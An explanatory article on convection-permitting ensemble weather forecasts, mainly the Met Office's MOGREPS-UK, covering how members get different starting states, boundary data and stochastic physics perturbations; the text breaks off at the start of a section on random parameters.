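# Convection-permitting ensemble weather forecasts: how the members are made to differ, checked against observations and used

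## What an ensemble forecast is and why fine-grid regional models need one

An ensemble forecast is a set of weather forecasts for the same period, made by running a computer model several times with small differences between the runs. The differences represent uncertainties, such as those in the current state of the atmosphere and in the model itself. Forecasters can be fairly confident of the outcome if the runs stay similar, but large differences between them mean that the weather is hard to predict that day. The share of runs with heavy rain gives a first estimate of its probability. A convection-permitting ensemble uses a regional model with a grid spacing of roughly 1 to 4 km, fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, though coarsely. The Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, runs one called MOGREPS-UK, the British part of its Global and Regional Ensemble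 Prediction System.

### How a computer model makes a forecast

A numerical forecast begins with an analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, radars and satellites measure the air at scattered places and times. A procedure called data assimilation combines those measurements with a short forecast from an earlier run, which fills the gaps between them. The resulting analysis gives the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. The model then uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each value will change over a short interval, adds the change, and repeats the calculation from the new values.

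According to the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models*, the UK ensemble has 70 levels and time steps of 100 seconds, with grid points 2.2 km apart over its inner area and 4 km apart towards the edges. The grid has about 39 million points in total, and a five-day forecast takes 4,320 steps.

Many weather processes, such as the fall of a single raindrop or an eddy of air over a hedge, are too small for a model's grid to resolve. Approximate formulas, called parametrizations, estimate their combined effect from the values on the grid. A microphysics scheme, for instance, estimates how much cloud water turns to rain and how fast the rain falls. Meteorologists revise these formulas regularly. The Met Office's *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview* describes the January 2026 upgrade, which gave the UK models new microphysics and cloud schemes and changed how they treat the land surface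 and the lowest layer of air.

### Where the errors come from, and why one run cannot show their size

Errors enter a regional forecast through its starting state, through the sides of its domain and through the formulation of the model.

Buizza and Richardson explain in *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (2017) that a forecast's starting state is wrong because instruments have errors and cover the globe unevenly, and because data assimilation relies on statistical approximations. The gaps in our knowledge of the starting state are worse at the scale of a thunderstorm. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) notes that moisture is hard to observe in kilometre-scale detail, and that the mixture of drops, hail and ice crystals inside a storm is too complex to determine in full.

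A regional model also needs lateral boundary conditions, the weather fed in at the sides of its domain from a larger model, and any error in the larger model's forecast comes in with them. A weather system moving at 50 km an hour covers 1,200 km in a day, so after a day or two much of the weather over Britain has entered the UK model from outside, and even a perfect analysis of the British Isles would no longer help much.

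Errors in model formulation include all those that come from the grid and the parametrizations. Baker, a meteorologist at the University of Reading, notes that these errors matter relatively more at smaller scales. They are also hard to separate from errors in the starting state, because each analysis includes a short forecast by the same imperfect model. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, suggests that model error may even be the main cause of error in the analysis where large groups of thunderstorms are active.

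A single run gives one value for tomorrow's rain and no margin of error. Forecasters can work out a typical error by comparing past runs with what happened, but the error on a particular day depends on that day's weather, and a typical error averages over predictable and unpredictable days. Palmer, Buizza and colleagues illustrate this in *Ensemble prediction* (2006) with the Lorenz model, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. They start many runs from a small ring of nearly identical states. The ring keeps its shape when it starts in one part of the model's range and scatters widely when it starts in another.

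The same article describes a betting game that puts a rough value on the difference. A casino sets odds on the temperature at Heathrow seven days ahead, using a bell curve centred on the best single forecast, with a width based on that forecast's past errors. A gambler spreads the stake according to ensemble probabilities. Over 2003 the gambler made a very large profit. Part of it may have come from a better central estimate, since the average of an ensemble tends to beat a single run at a week's range. The game therefore does not isolate the value of knowing the day's uncertainty, but it does show that the ensemble contains useful information that a single run and its error record lack.

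### What a convection-permitting grid changes

Convection is the rising of warm, moist air, and in a thunderstorm the rising column may be only a few kilometres wide. A 24 km grid is too coarse to represent such a column, so a parametrization has to estimate how much rain the storms in each grid box would produce. *Convection-permitting models* (Clark, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) defines the finer models as those that treat the motion of convective air accurately enough for modellers to switch that parametrization off. Showers then form, move and decay on the grid itself. According to the review, these models produce more realistic rainfall and, over suitably large areas, more skilful rainfall forecasts than coarser models.

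A convection-permitting grid may resolve storms only partly, since a storm cell can span just a few grid lengths. Palmer places one group of American ensembles in a "grey zone" where the model neither resolves convective systems properly nor parametrizes them adequately.

Fine-grid models are more realistic, but their errors grow much faster. Large weather systems last for days, while a single rain cell can grow or die in 15 minutes, so even a two-hour forecast has to follow several generations of cells. *Atmospheric predictability at synoptic versus cloud-resolving scales* (Hohenegger and Schär, 2008) compared a global ensemble on an 80 km grid with a regional model on a 2.2 km grid. Small differences between runs took 40 hours to double in the global system and 4 hours in the regional one. At those rates, a small error would grow in a day by about half in the global system and 64-fold in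 the regional one, provided that it did not level off first.

They also measured how long the response to a small change stays proportional to the change, so that doubling the change doubles the effect. The response stayed proportional for 54 hours in the global system and for an hour and a half in the fine-grid model. By this measure, a ten-day global forecast corresponds to about seven hours on the fine grid. This matters for ensemble design because several methods for choosing starting perturbations were developed for global ensembles and assume a proportional response.

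Even very small initial errors can grow quickly in a forecast of storms. Selz and Craig (2015), in *Upscale Error Growth in a High-Resolution Simulation of a Summertime Weather Event*, simulated four stormy days of July 2007 over Europe and the eastern Atlantic with a 2.8 km model. They then made four more runs that were identical except for random noise of about a hundredth of a degree, added to the temperature at every grid point at a different time of day in each run. The energy of the difference between the runs at first grew by a factor of 2.7 about every half hour. This energy depends on the square of the differences in wind and temperature, so the differences themselves took about an hour to grow by the same factor. This early growth took place in the areas of rain and levelled off there after 3 to 10 hours. The article adopts the standard explanation that growth stops because the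 storm cells have by then moved to entirely different positions in the two runs. Slower growth over hundreds of kilometres followed.

Noise of that size is far below any realistic error in an analysis, so better observations alone would not make the positions of individual storms predictable a day ahead. The experiment covers one spell of intense summer convection, and the noise would grow much less on a quiet winter day. But Weyn and Durran (2018) list several other model comparisons in which errors also grew faster on convection-permitting grids than on coarse ones.

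Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of grid columns and usually requires a time step half as long, so the same forecast takes about eight times the computing. In a 2011 talk, Nigel Roberts of the Met Office estimated that a 500-metre model needs no less than 45 times the computing of a 1.5 km one. Weather centres therefore run their fine grids over a limited area, which must be given data at its lateral boundaries. Errors in that data enter the forecast, but the boundaries also limit error growth. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, warns that they hold back the growth of large-scale errors and so make the weather look more predictable than it is. If every member received the same boundary data, they would all have the same incoming weather, even if it was wrong. In MOGREPS-UK, each member takes its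 boundary data from a corresponding member of the Met Office's global ensemble.

With a fixed amount of computing, a centre has to choose between one very detailed forecast and several slightly coarser ones. In *The Met Office convective-scale ensemble, MOGREPS-UK*, Hagelin, Son and colleagues (2017) compared the ensemble over three months with the UKV, the Met Office's single UK forecast on a finer grid. They used neighbourhood verification, which essentially treats nearby grid points as alternative outcomes, so that a single forecast can be scored as a set of probabilities. Even when scored this way, the UKV did worse than the ensemble on every variable they considered. In separate month-long trials, they used extra computing for a larger domain, a finer grid or more members. Each brought some benefit, and adding members helped most, especially for rain.

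### Members, control, mean and spread

Each forecast in an ensemble is a member. The control member starts from the unperturbed analysis and uses the unperturbed model physics. In a perturbed member, the centre has altered the starting state, the boundary conditions or the physics. Suppose that six members give these rainfall totals for one town on one afternoon:

| Member | Control | Perturbed 1 | Perturbed 2 | Perturbed 3 | Perturbed 4 | Perturbed 5 |
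|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

The ensemble mean is 24 divided by 6, or 4 mm, an amount that no member forecasts. The spread is how far the members lie from one another, usually measured as their standard deviation about the mean. The deviations here are −2, −4, −3, 1, 1 and 7 mm, and their squares add up to 80. Dividing by five (one less than the number of members) and taking the square root gives a spread of 4 mm. One member in six exceeds 10 mm, so a simple count gives a 17% chance of such a downpour, which the control forecast of 2 mm would not have indicated on its own.

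Suppose the town's rain gauge collects 9 mm. One afternoon cannot show whether the forecast was good, because a 17% probability of exceeding 10 mm is compatible with either outcome. Over many afternoons, forecasters can test reliability, the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Buizza and Richardson give the example of an event forecast with 80% probability, which in a reliable ensemble happens on 80% of such occasions. For the town, forecasters would collect all the afternoons on which exactly one member of six exceeded 10 mm and check whether the gauge did so on about a sixth of them. A forecast that repeated the long-term frequency of rain every day would be reliable but of little use, so forecasters also want the spread to be as small as reliability allows.

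Palmer and colleagues show how reliability constrains an ensemble's spread. In a perfectly reliable ensemble, the truth behaves statistically like one more member, so over many forecasts its average squared distance from the ensemble mean must equal that of a member. The truth's average squared distance is the squared error of the ensemble mean, and the members' is the squared spread. In a large, reliable ensemble, the typical spread therefore equals the typical error of the mean. An ensemble with less spread than error is underspread, and its forecasts are overconfident. Gainford and colleagues (2024), in *Improvements in the spread–skill relationship of precipitation*, describe convective-scale ensembles as frequently overconfident. Correcting this requires more spread, smaller errors or both.

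### From global ensembles to MOGREPS-UK

Ensembles began with global models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issued single forecasts from 1979. In the 1980s its researchers tried adding random perturbations to the starting state, but the forecasts were too similar to be informative. American centres tried combining forecasts from successive start times, but the oldest were too inaccurate to help with the first week of the forecast. ECMWF then turned to perturbations calculated to grow quickly, and produced its first ensemble forecasts on 24 November 1992 (Barkmeijer and colleagues, 2013, *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*). The ensemble had 33 members and ran three times a week, with a grid spacing that ECMWF gives as about 210 km. The United States started an operational ensemble at about the same time. Canada followed in 1995 with the first ensemble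 to represent errors in the model as well as in the starting state.

The Met Office conceived MOGREPS in 2002 for shorter ranges. Its first regional version had 24 members on a 24 km grid over the North Atlantic and Europe, with parametrized convection. Mylne, who led the development, recalls in *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office* (2025) that convection-allowing models then brought "rapid error growth on timescales of hours" and with it the need for an ensemble at that scale. MOGREPS-UK started in 2012, in time for the London Olympics, with 12 members on a 2.2 km grid. A June 2012 Met Office poster describes a 36-hour forecast every six hours, intended to give probabilities of local weather, above all of thunderstorms that cause floods.

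In 2019 the Met Office raised the number of members to 18 by combining runs from successive hours, and the forecasts now reach five days ahead. Mylne expected a 1.5 km grid from 2026, but the configuration the Met Office introduced that January still uses a 2.2 km grid. He also lists too little spread between members as one of the system's continuing problems.

Three questions remain about an ensemble of this kind. The first is how much each change to the starting state, the boundaries and the physics contributes to its spread. The second is how the control differs from the other members. The Met Office's *Understanding ensemble forecasting* describes every member as equally likely, yet only the control starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere, without added perturbations. The third is what we can infer from comparing the members with observations, since a gauge samples one point,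 a member represents an average over a grid box, and the real weather happens only once.

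## How members are given different starting states and boundary conditions

Most of the large-scale differences between the members of a regional ensemble come from its driving ensemble, the larger-scale ensemble that surrounds it. MOGREPS-G, the Met Office's global ensemble, drives MOGREPS-UK and has a grid spacing of about 20 km over Britain. It provides the weather at the edges of the UK domain throughout the forecast and the perturbations in the members' starting states.

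*Exploiting the Benefits of Convection-Permitting Ensembles* (Gainford, 2025) reports that each of the 17 perturbed members of the Met Office's global ensemble has its own data assimilation, which uses the same observations as the others but a different short forecast. The Met Office then shifts the resulting states part of the way towards its single best global analysis. It also applies several kinds of inflation to enlarge the differences between members, which would otherwise be too alike.

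### How weather enters through the edges

A weather model calculates changes in the air at each grid point partly from values at neighbouring points. At the edge of a regional domain, some of those neighbours are missing, so the driving model must supply their values. Interpolation between the driving model's columns fills in the finer grid; a 4 km grid, for example, has 25 columns for every one in a 20 km grid. The data must also be adjusted vertically because the two models have different levels and terrain. Interpolation adds no detail, so if the driving model was too coarse to represent a line of showers, the converted data will not contain it either.

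The regional model also needs boundary values more often than the driving model saves them. MOGREPS-UK has a time step of 100 seconds, but boundary data typically come every one to three hours, so the model interpolates between them. This works for slow changes but can damage narrow features. A front moving at 20 m/s travels 72 km in an hour and 216 km in three. Halfway between two updates, linear interpolation averages the earlier and later values, so a narrow front becomes two fronts of half strength with a gap where the real one should be. More frequent updates reduce the problem but require storing and moving more data.

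If the driving values applied only to the outermost row of points, any disagreement between the two models would appear as a sudden jump, and waves on their way out of the domain could reflect back into it. Regional models therefore commonly have a relaxation zone, a strip several grid points wide in which the model mixes the two sets of values at every step:

new value = w × driving value + (1 − w) × regional value

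The weight w is 1 at the edge and falls to 0 at the inner side of the strip. If the driving model has a temperature of 10°C and the regional model has 12°C, weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at successive points inwards give temperatures of 10, 10.5, 11 and 11.5°C. Beyond the strip, the regional model runs without this blending.

Air entering the regional model's domain contains no explicitly simulated showers, because the global model parametrizes convection. The regional model has to develop them itself, a process called spin-up. The 4 km outer part of the MOGREPS-UK grid gives showers space to form before the air reaches the 2.2 km grid over the British Isles. According to the Met Office's *Changes & Updates*, the January 2026 upgrade also added random perturbations to the lowest layer of air near the edges of the domain, to maintain a minimum of spin-up there.

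### How long boundary differences take to reach the interior

The Met Office pairs each UK member with a global member. A front may reach Ireland at noon in one global member and at three in the afternoon in another, with the centre of the low 100 km further south. Each UK member receives its global member's version of the front and adds its own detail. Global runs take several hours to produce, so the run driving a UK member is 5 to 10 hours old when that member starts. The differences between the global members have had that long to grow before they enter the UK forecast.

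Boundary differences travel inwards mostly with the wind. In a steady westerly of 20 m/s, they reach the centre of a domain 1,000 km wide after about 7 hours, and after about 14 hours all the air in the domain has come from outside. Air takes about 56 hours to cross the same domain in a slack summer flow of 5 m/s, and less than 6 hours in a 50 m/s jet stream. Because wind speed varies with height, air from outside replaces the original air sooner at some heights than at others. Some pressure changes also spread inwards faster than the air itself.

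Doubling the width of the domain doubles the crossing time. Gainford's grid-point counts imply that the inner grid of MOGREPS-UK measures about 930 by 1,200 km, close in size to the domain in the example. The whole domain, including its coarser outer part, must be between 1,600 and 2,200 km from west to east, so air moving at 20 m/s would cross it in 23 to 31 hours. In the studies Gainford reviews, the boundaries became the main source of spread in rainfall after 6 to 12 hours on small domains, and typically after 24 hours on domains about the size of the Met Office's.

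A larger domain gives the regional model more time to develop its own storms before the driving model's weather replaces what was there at the start, but it also takes more computing power to run. Of the three upgrades that Hagelin and colleagues compared, the Met Office had already adopted only the larger domain when their paper was published.

Members could instead start from different states but all receive the control's boundary data. With the 20 m/s westerly and the 1,000 km domain, air from the same global forecast would then fill the western half of every member after 7 hours and the whole of it after 14. Some spread would survive, because storms amplify the small differences that remain and random changes to the physics add new ones. But if the global control brought the next front in six hours late, every member would too, and their agreement would make the timing look certain.

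A five-day regional forecast would make little sense if every member had the same boundary conditions. Mylne, Porson and colleagues (2019) note in *MOGREPS-UK* that centres conventionally run convection-permitting models for only a day or two, because after that, uncertainty in the boundary data causes very large errors in the detail of any single forecast. Members with different boundary conditions can at least sample the kinds of severe weather that might arrive.

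Pairing ties the regional ensemble closely to the driving one. If every global member has a front arriving too early, the UK members probably will too. The number of driving members also limits how many regional members can have their own boundary data. Some centres cannot run a regional member for every driving member, so they use a clustering algorithm to group driving members with similar weather and run a regional member from the most central one in each group.

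### Downscaling and recentring

The simplest way to make a starting state is direct downscaling, in which a centre starts the regional model from each driving member's state, interpolated onto the fine grid. The interior and the boundaries then come from the same global forecast, so the large-scale weather matches across the edge. However, the starting state contains no storm-scale detail, which the regional model has to develop during the first hours of the forecast (spin-up). The method also doesn't use any fine-grid analysis the centre may have. The Korean Meteorological Agency started a 2.2 km ensemble this way from the Met Office's global members, before it switched to its own global model.

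Recentring keeps the differences between the driving members but moves them onto a better starting point. For MOGREPS-UK, that point is the analysis made for the UKV, the Met Office's single UK forecast, on a grid of 1.5 km. The starting state of perturbed member i is

sᵢ = a + (gᵢ − ḡ)

where a is the UKV analysis, gᵢ is the state of global member i, and ḡ is the mean of the 17 perturbed global members. The bracket is the perturbation. Suppose that at one grid point the UKV analysis has a temperature of 15.0°C and the global mean is 14.2°C. A global member with 13.5°C has a perturbation of −0.7, so the corresponding UK member starts at 14.3°C. Another, with 14.9°C, has a perturbation of +0.7 and gives a UK member that starts at 15.7°C.

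The boundary data still come from the global members, at 13.5 and 14.9°C, so near the edge the first and second UK members are each 0.8 degrees warmer than the air entering them. The difference is the same for every perturbed member, because sᵢ − gᵢ = a − ḡ. When the perturbation and the boundary data come from the same global forecast, the only mismatch at the edge is the gap between the UK analysis and the global mean. If the Met Office paired the perturbation from one global member with boundary data from another, each UK member would have a further mismatch of its own.

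The perturbations come from a 20 km grid, which is too coarse to represent individual storms. All the fine detail is in the analysis, so members that start from the same analysis begin with similar showers in similar places. Mylne and colleagues explain that there is not yet a good theoretical basis for generating starting perturbations at high resolution, so the Met Office used the coarse ones and let small-scale spread develop during the forecast.

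### Regional assimilation and blending

A centre can also run a separate data assimilation on the fine grid for every member. The members then start with different storms, each consistent with the observations within their errors, and showers are present from the first time step. The boundary conditions still come from another system. A front inside a member may lie slightly further east than in the driving member that supplies its boundary conditions, and the resulting mismatch at the boundary will differ from one member to the next.

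Tennant (2015), in *Improving initial condition perturbations for MOGREPS-UK*, tried "perpetual cycling", a simpler way of giving each member its own fine detail. Each member started from its own six-hour forecast in the previous cycle, and only its boundary data were new. Tennant compared this with direct downscaling and with recentring on the UKV analysis. Recentring did best on standard verification measures and did well in three case studies, but the cycling run suggested that some variables, such as visibility, would benefit from separate fine-scale perturbations. Fog depends on very local conditions, so one would expect coarse perturbations to fall short there.

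The largest weather patterns are hard to analyse accurately on a limited domain. A trough 1,500 km long barely fits inside the UK domain, and the regional assimilation lacks the observations beyond the edge that would determine its shape. The global analysis is usually more accurate at that scale but less accurate at the scale of a storm. Blending takes the broad pattern from the global model and the detail from the regional one.

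The Met Office version, large-scale blending, modifies the short UKV forecast that the assimilation starts from, before the new observations are added. A filter replaces part of that forecast's large-scale content with the global model's. According to Gainford, the filter starts to affect patterns larger than about 400 km. Above about 1,100 km the blended state is 75% global and 25% regional, which the developers chose because it gave the best forecasts. The Met Office blends wind, potential temperature, pressure and density. Water vapour needs an extra correction that moves relative humidity back towards the regional state to prevent spurious rain at the start of the forecast.

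Blending brings the UK analysis closer to the global forecast at large scales, so it should narrow the gap a − ḡ that recentring leaves at the edge. When the Met Office blended in cycles that had no new boundary data, the blending and the assimilation tended to push the large scales in opposite directions. The Met Office therefore blended only every six hours, at 03, 09, 15 and 21 UTC, and the short forecasts linking the cycles carried the effect to the other hours. In a 17-day summer trial, the spread of the ensemble's rainfall forecasts matched their errors slightly better with blending.

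### ECMWF's scale-selective recentring

Recentring can also create weather that is absent from all the fields it combines. For example, the analysis might place a cyclone 30 hPa deep at point A, while one ensemble member places it at point B. Because the members' positions differ, the ensemble mean might have a broad low 15 hPa deep covering both points. Adding the member's perturbation from the mean to the analysis gives −30 + 0 + 15 = −15 hPa at A, and 0 − 30 + 15 = −15 hPa at B. The new member therefore starts with two shallow cyclones instead of one deep one.

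Recentring deformed a tropical cyclone in some of the starting states of ECMWF's global ensemble, which has a 9 km grid. The ensemble's starting perturbations come partly from an ensemble of data assimilations. Those runs use a configuration that needs less computing than the main analysis, and their observations stop six hours earlier, so recentring on the main analysis makes the forecasts more skilful. In *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions*, Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues examined Tropical Cyclone Freddy, which crossed the Indian Ocean in February 2023. About a third of the 50 members started with a badly deformed cyclone, and some of these cyclones had two centres. The deformities were absent from the main analysis and from the assimilation runs that the team checked, and they vanished within the first 24 hours of the forecast.

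Their remedy starts by rearranging the recentring formula. With c for the main analysis, eⱼ for an assimilation member and ē for the mean of those members, c + (eⱼ − ē) is the same as eⱼ + (c − ē). In the second form, the centre takes the member as it is and shifts it by an amount common to all members. ECMWF now filters that shift:

starting state = eⱼ + F(c − ē)

The filter F removes everything smaller than about 250 km, so each member keeps its own cyclone and only the broad pattern around it moves towards the main analysis. The cut-off is a compromise. A cut-off of about 400 km made the forecasts noticeably worse because too little of the newer analysis got through, while one of about 160 km left significant distortions around tropical cyclones.

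With the filter, none of Freddy's 50 members had a major deformation. The effect on forecast skill over two three-month trials was close to neutral, so the reason for the change is that it makes the first day of the forecast more realistic. ECMWF introduced it on 12 May 2026.

Each ECMWF member now gets its fine detail from its own assimilation, while the members of the Met Office's MOGREPS-UK get theirs from the shared UKV analysis. Adding perturbations to a shared analysis, the step that produced the doubled cyclones, could in principle do the same in MOGREPS-UK when global members disagree about the position of a sharp low. Because the MOGREPS-UK perturbations are coarser, the effect would not reach the scale of single storms.

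### MOGREPS-UK from 2012 to 2026

The Met Office has changed the way MOGREPS-UK members start twice since the system began in 2012. Webster, in *Overview of Convection Permitting Ensembles Work at the Met Office*, sets the three designs side by side:

| | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Downscaled from the global ensemble | UKV analysis plus global perturbations | UKV analysis plus global perturbations |
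| New runs | Every 6 hours | Every 6 hours | Every hour |
| Members | 12 | 12 | 18, from six hours of runs |
| Forecast length | 36 hours | 54 hours | 120 hours |
| Stochastic physics | No | Yes | Yes |

MOGREPS-UK originally had one control member and eleven perturbed members. The global ensemble had a grid spacing of about 32 km at the time, so one of its grid boxes covered more than 200 boxes of the UK grid (Johnson, Swinbank and Tennant, 2013, *Representation of initial conditions in the MOGREPS-UK ensemble*). Johnson and colleagues were already investigating recentring and cycling as alternatives to direct downscaling. The Met Office switched to recentring in March 2016, following Tennant's results.

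By 2019 the UKV had a new analysis every hour, but the ensemble used only one in six. The Met Office replaced the six-hourly batch with time-lagging, in which three members start each hour from the latest analysis and the ensemble consists of the runs from the last six hours.

Time-lagging partly makes up for the lack of fine-scale perturbations. Members that start at 09 and 10 UTC begin from different UKV analyses, the later of which includes an extra hour of radar and other observations, so their showers differ from the start. The Met Office's *Improvements to the UK ensemble* (2019) attributes the small-scale part of the spread to these different start times and analyses, and the large-scale part to the global perturbations and boundaries. However, the differences between successive analyses are a convenient substitute for a proper estimate of analysis error, because they show how far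 an hour of new observations moved the analysis. An error that the observations never correct will be present in all six analyses.

Lagging also means that some members are older than others. In the ensemble available after the 10 UTC run, a forecast for 16 UTC combines members that started 6 hours before that time with members that started 11 hours before it. The older members have missed the latest observations and are likely to be less accurate, so the 18 members may not be interchangeable. Porson, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Recent upgrades to the Met Office convective-scale ensemble*, found that the new design improved forecasts at all lead times, but only with the extra members. The upgrade also took much more computing, raising the daily total from 2,592 forecast hours (twelve 54-hour runs four times a day) to 8,640 (three 120-hour runs every hour).

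The Met Office's data documentation lists one control and two perturbed members for the 05, 11, 17 and 23 UTC runs, and three perturbed members for every other hour. The full ensemble combines six consecutive hourly runs, so it always has one control and 17 perturbed members. The Met Office's table of operational models for 2026 has the same schedule. The control's age varies with the time of day. It is among the newest members at 11 UTC but among the oldest at 10 UTC, when it comes from the 05 UTC run and has not used the analyses from the five hours since.

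The schedule follows from the global ensemble, which also has a control and 17 perturbed members and runs every six hours. The 06 UTC global run drives the UK runs from 11 to 16 UTC, which use each global member once. At 16 UTC, all 18 UK members therefore use the same global run. At 13 UTC, nine use the 00 UTC global run and nine use the 06 UTC run, and this mix adds some large-scale variety.

Time-lagging makes the recentring in MOGREPS-UK less exact than the formula implies. The 17 perturbations add up to zero only if they are all applied at the same time to the same analysis. Each hour's run uses only two or three of them, and their average may not be zero. If three members have perturbations of +0.7, +0.4 and −0.2 degrees, they start on average 0.3 degrees warmer than the analysis. These offsets partly cancel over six hours, but the analysis and the perturbations both change during that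 time.

### The French and German alternatives

Météo-France and Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), the French and German weather services, focus more on fine-scale differences in the starting states. According to Gainford's survey of operational forecasting systems, the French AROME ensemble has 25 members on a 1.3 km grid and runs for 51 hours. It recentres, as the Met Office does, but its perturbations come from a 3.2 km ensemble instead of a global one, so they can include differences between individual storms. The boundaries come from selected members of Météo-France's global ensemble. Because the perturbations and boundaries have different sources, they may not agree at the edge of the domain, whereas in MOGREPS-UK they do.

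DWD's ICON-D2 ensemble has 20 members on a 2.1 km grid. A local ensemble Kalman filter produces a separate starting state for each member, without a shared central analysis. The filter uses the spread among short forecasts to estimate their uncertainty at each place, and gives observations more weight where the forecasts disagree. The starting states take nothing directly from the global ensemble. They already contain fine detail, so the forecasts are useful as soon as the run starts. A 13 km European ensemble supplies the boundary conditions.

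These choices suit the length of the forecasts. ICON-D2 starts every three hours and runs for 48 hours, and DWD has added a rapidly updating version that starts every hour and runs for only 14. Air moving at 20 m/s takes 14 hours to cross 1,000 km, so the starting state still matters over much of a domain that size at the end of the shorter forecast. MOGREPS-UK runs for five days, and for most of that time its large-scale weather comes from the global members through the boundaries.

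## How random changes to the model's physics represent model error

Members with different starting states and boundary data still run the same model. If its formulas make snow fall too slowly, every member has that error, and their agreement on when the snow will reach the ground is little evidence that the timing is right. Stochastic physics randomly changes the formulas, or the values they produce, while the forecast runs, so that members also differ in how they treat processes too small for the grid.

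### Why one grid-scale state has many possible outcomes

A parametrization takes the average temperature, humidity and wind in a grid box and calculates a tendency, the rate at which unresolved processes change those averages. A deterministic parametrization always gives the same tendency for the same averages, but in the real atmosphere the tendency varies. On a sunny morning, warm air rises from the ground in separate plumes called thermals. Two boxes with identical averages may contain different numbers of thermals and so warm at different rates. Reid and Morcrette, in *Stochastic perturbation of inputs to parametrisation schemes machine-learnt from high-resolution model variability*, summarise the case for a random element: each grid-scale state is compatible with a distribution of tendencies, and a deterministic formula can at best give the mean.

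This variability matters more on a fine grid. If thermals occur independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With an average of one thermal per square kilometre, a 20 km grid box contains about 400, give or take 20, or 5%. A 2.2 km box contains about five, give or take 2.2, or about 45%. Berner, Achatz and colleagues (2015) make the same point in *Stochastic Parameterization* about the "grey zone" of partly resolved processes, where each box contains too few eddies for the law of large numbers to hold, so the average no longer describes what happens in any particular box.

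Parametrizations can also get the average itself wrong. Tsyrulnikov, Astakhova and Gayfulin (2023), in *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction*, separate the two kinds of error. If P is the parametrized tendency, π is the true one, and E(π) is the average of the true tendencies over all the small-scale states compatible with the grid-box averages, then

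P − π = [P − E(π)] − [π − E(π)]

Suppose the states compatible with the grid-box averages warm the air by 1.0°C an hour on average, the parametrization gives 1.2°C, and the true rate on one occasion is 0.7°C. The total error is 0.5°C an hour. A better formula could remove 0.2°C, but the other 0.3°C would remain because it cannot be determined from those averages. Tsyrulnikov and colleagues expect the unavoidable part to vary over short distances and times, and the errors in the formula to extend over larger areas and last longer.

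### Multiplying the tendencies

The stochastically perturbed parametrization tendencies scheme, or SPPT, leaves the parametrizations alone and changes their combined result. At each time step the model adds up the tendencies from radiation, turbulence, clouds and other processes, and multiplies the total by a random factor:

perturbed tendency = (1 + r) × tendency

The number r is zero on average and varies smoothly across the map and through time. The scheme updates it with a first-order autoregressive process, in which each new value is mostly a copy of the last one:

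r(new) = φ × r(old) + √(1 − φ²) × σ × ε

Here σ is the typical size of r, and ε is a fresh random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The memory φ equals exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the time step and τ is the time r takes to lose most of its correlation with its earlier value. The square-root factor keeps the typical size of r at σ however long the forecast runs.

With a time step of 100 seconds, a τ of six hours and a σ of 0.3, φ is 0.9954 and the square root is 0.096. If r is now 0.20 and the random draw is +1, the new value is 0.9954 × 0.20 + 0.096 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.228. Where the parametrizations would warm the air by 1.20°C an hour, this member warms it by 1.47°C. Another member, with an r of −0.228, warms it by 0.93°C.

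Independent draws at every grid point would produce speckled noise that mostly cancels out. SPPT schemes therefore usually update a set of broad wave patterns and add them together, so neighbouring points have similar values of r. Tsyrulnikov and colleagues cite a 2.2 km ensemble that needed patterns about 500 km across, lasting six hours, to produce substantial spread. Patterns of that size act more like an error in the formula that persists across a whole region, and cannot represent the chance number of thermals in a grid box.

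SPPT multiplies the tendency by a random factor, so it has no effect where the tendency is zero. Reid and Morcrette give the example of a column of air that is, on average, just too stable for convection to start. In reality, part of the area may be warm or moist enough to start it. If the convection parametrization does not activate, its tendency is zero and no value of r will produce a storm. When it does activate, SPPT still cannot make the cloud taller, because the tendency above the predicted cloud top is also zero. A convection-permitting model simulates storms on its grid, but a similar limit applies to its microphysics. The microphysics tendency is zero in clear air, so SPPT can change conditions there only through the turbulence and radiation tendencies.

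The same r also applies to every variable and, in the standard design, to every height in the column. If radiation cools the air too much while turbulence moistens it too little, one factor cannot correct both, because it raises or lowers them together. The scheme must keep r between −1 and 1, since a value below −1 would turn heating into cooling. This range limits how much spread the scheme can generate.

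SPPT also does not conserve water and energy locally. Suppose that evaporating rain adds 1.0 gram of vapour to each kilogram of air and cools it by 2.5°C. If r is 0.2, the air instead gains 1.2 grams and cools by 3.0°C. SPPT usually perturbs temperature, wind and humidity but leaves the rain itself unchanged, so no additional rain evaporates to supply the extra 0.2 grams of vapour. The same problem arises at the ground, where the heat leaving the surface no longer matches the heat the air receives. According to slides from ECMWF, its forecasts corrected the global totals afterwards, which in effect moved energy and water between distant places without any physical process.

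Several variants address some of these problems. One uses a separate random pattern for each parametrization. Tsyrulnikov and colleagues propose adding a random amount scaled to the average size of the tendency in the surrounding area, so a grid point with no tendency of its own can still be perturbed if nearby points have one. Their scheme uses independent patterns for different variables, and they did not try to restore conservation. Reid and Morcrette instead perturb the temperature profile before the parametrizations use it, so that convection can start where the average profile would have prevented it. They trained a neural network on 1.5 km simulations to estimate how much temperature varies within a coarse grid box. The method is designed for global models, and they have tested it only in a single column of air over the tropical Pacific.

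### Varying the parameters

Parametrizations contain many numbers whose best values are uncertain, such as the speed at which snow of a given size falls. The random parameter scheme, or RP, changes these numbers during the forecast. A typical update has the same autoregressive form as in SPPT:

p(new) = p₀ + φ × [p(old) − p₀] + random step

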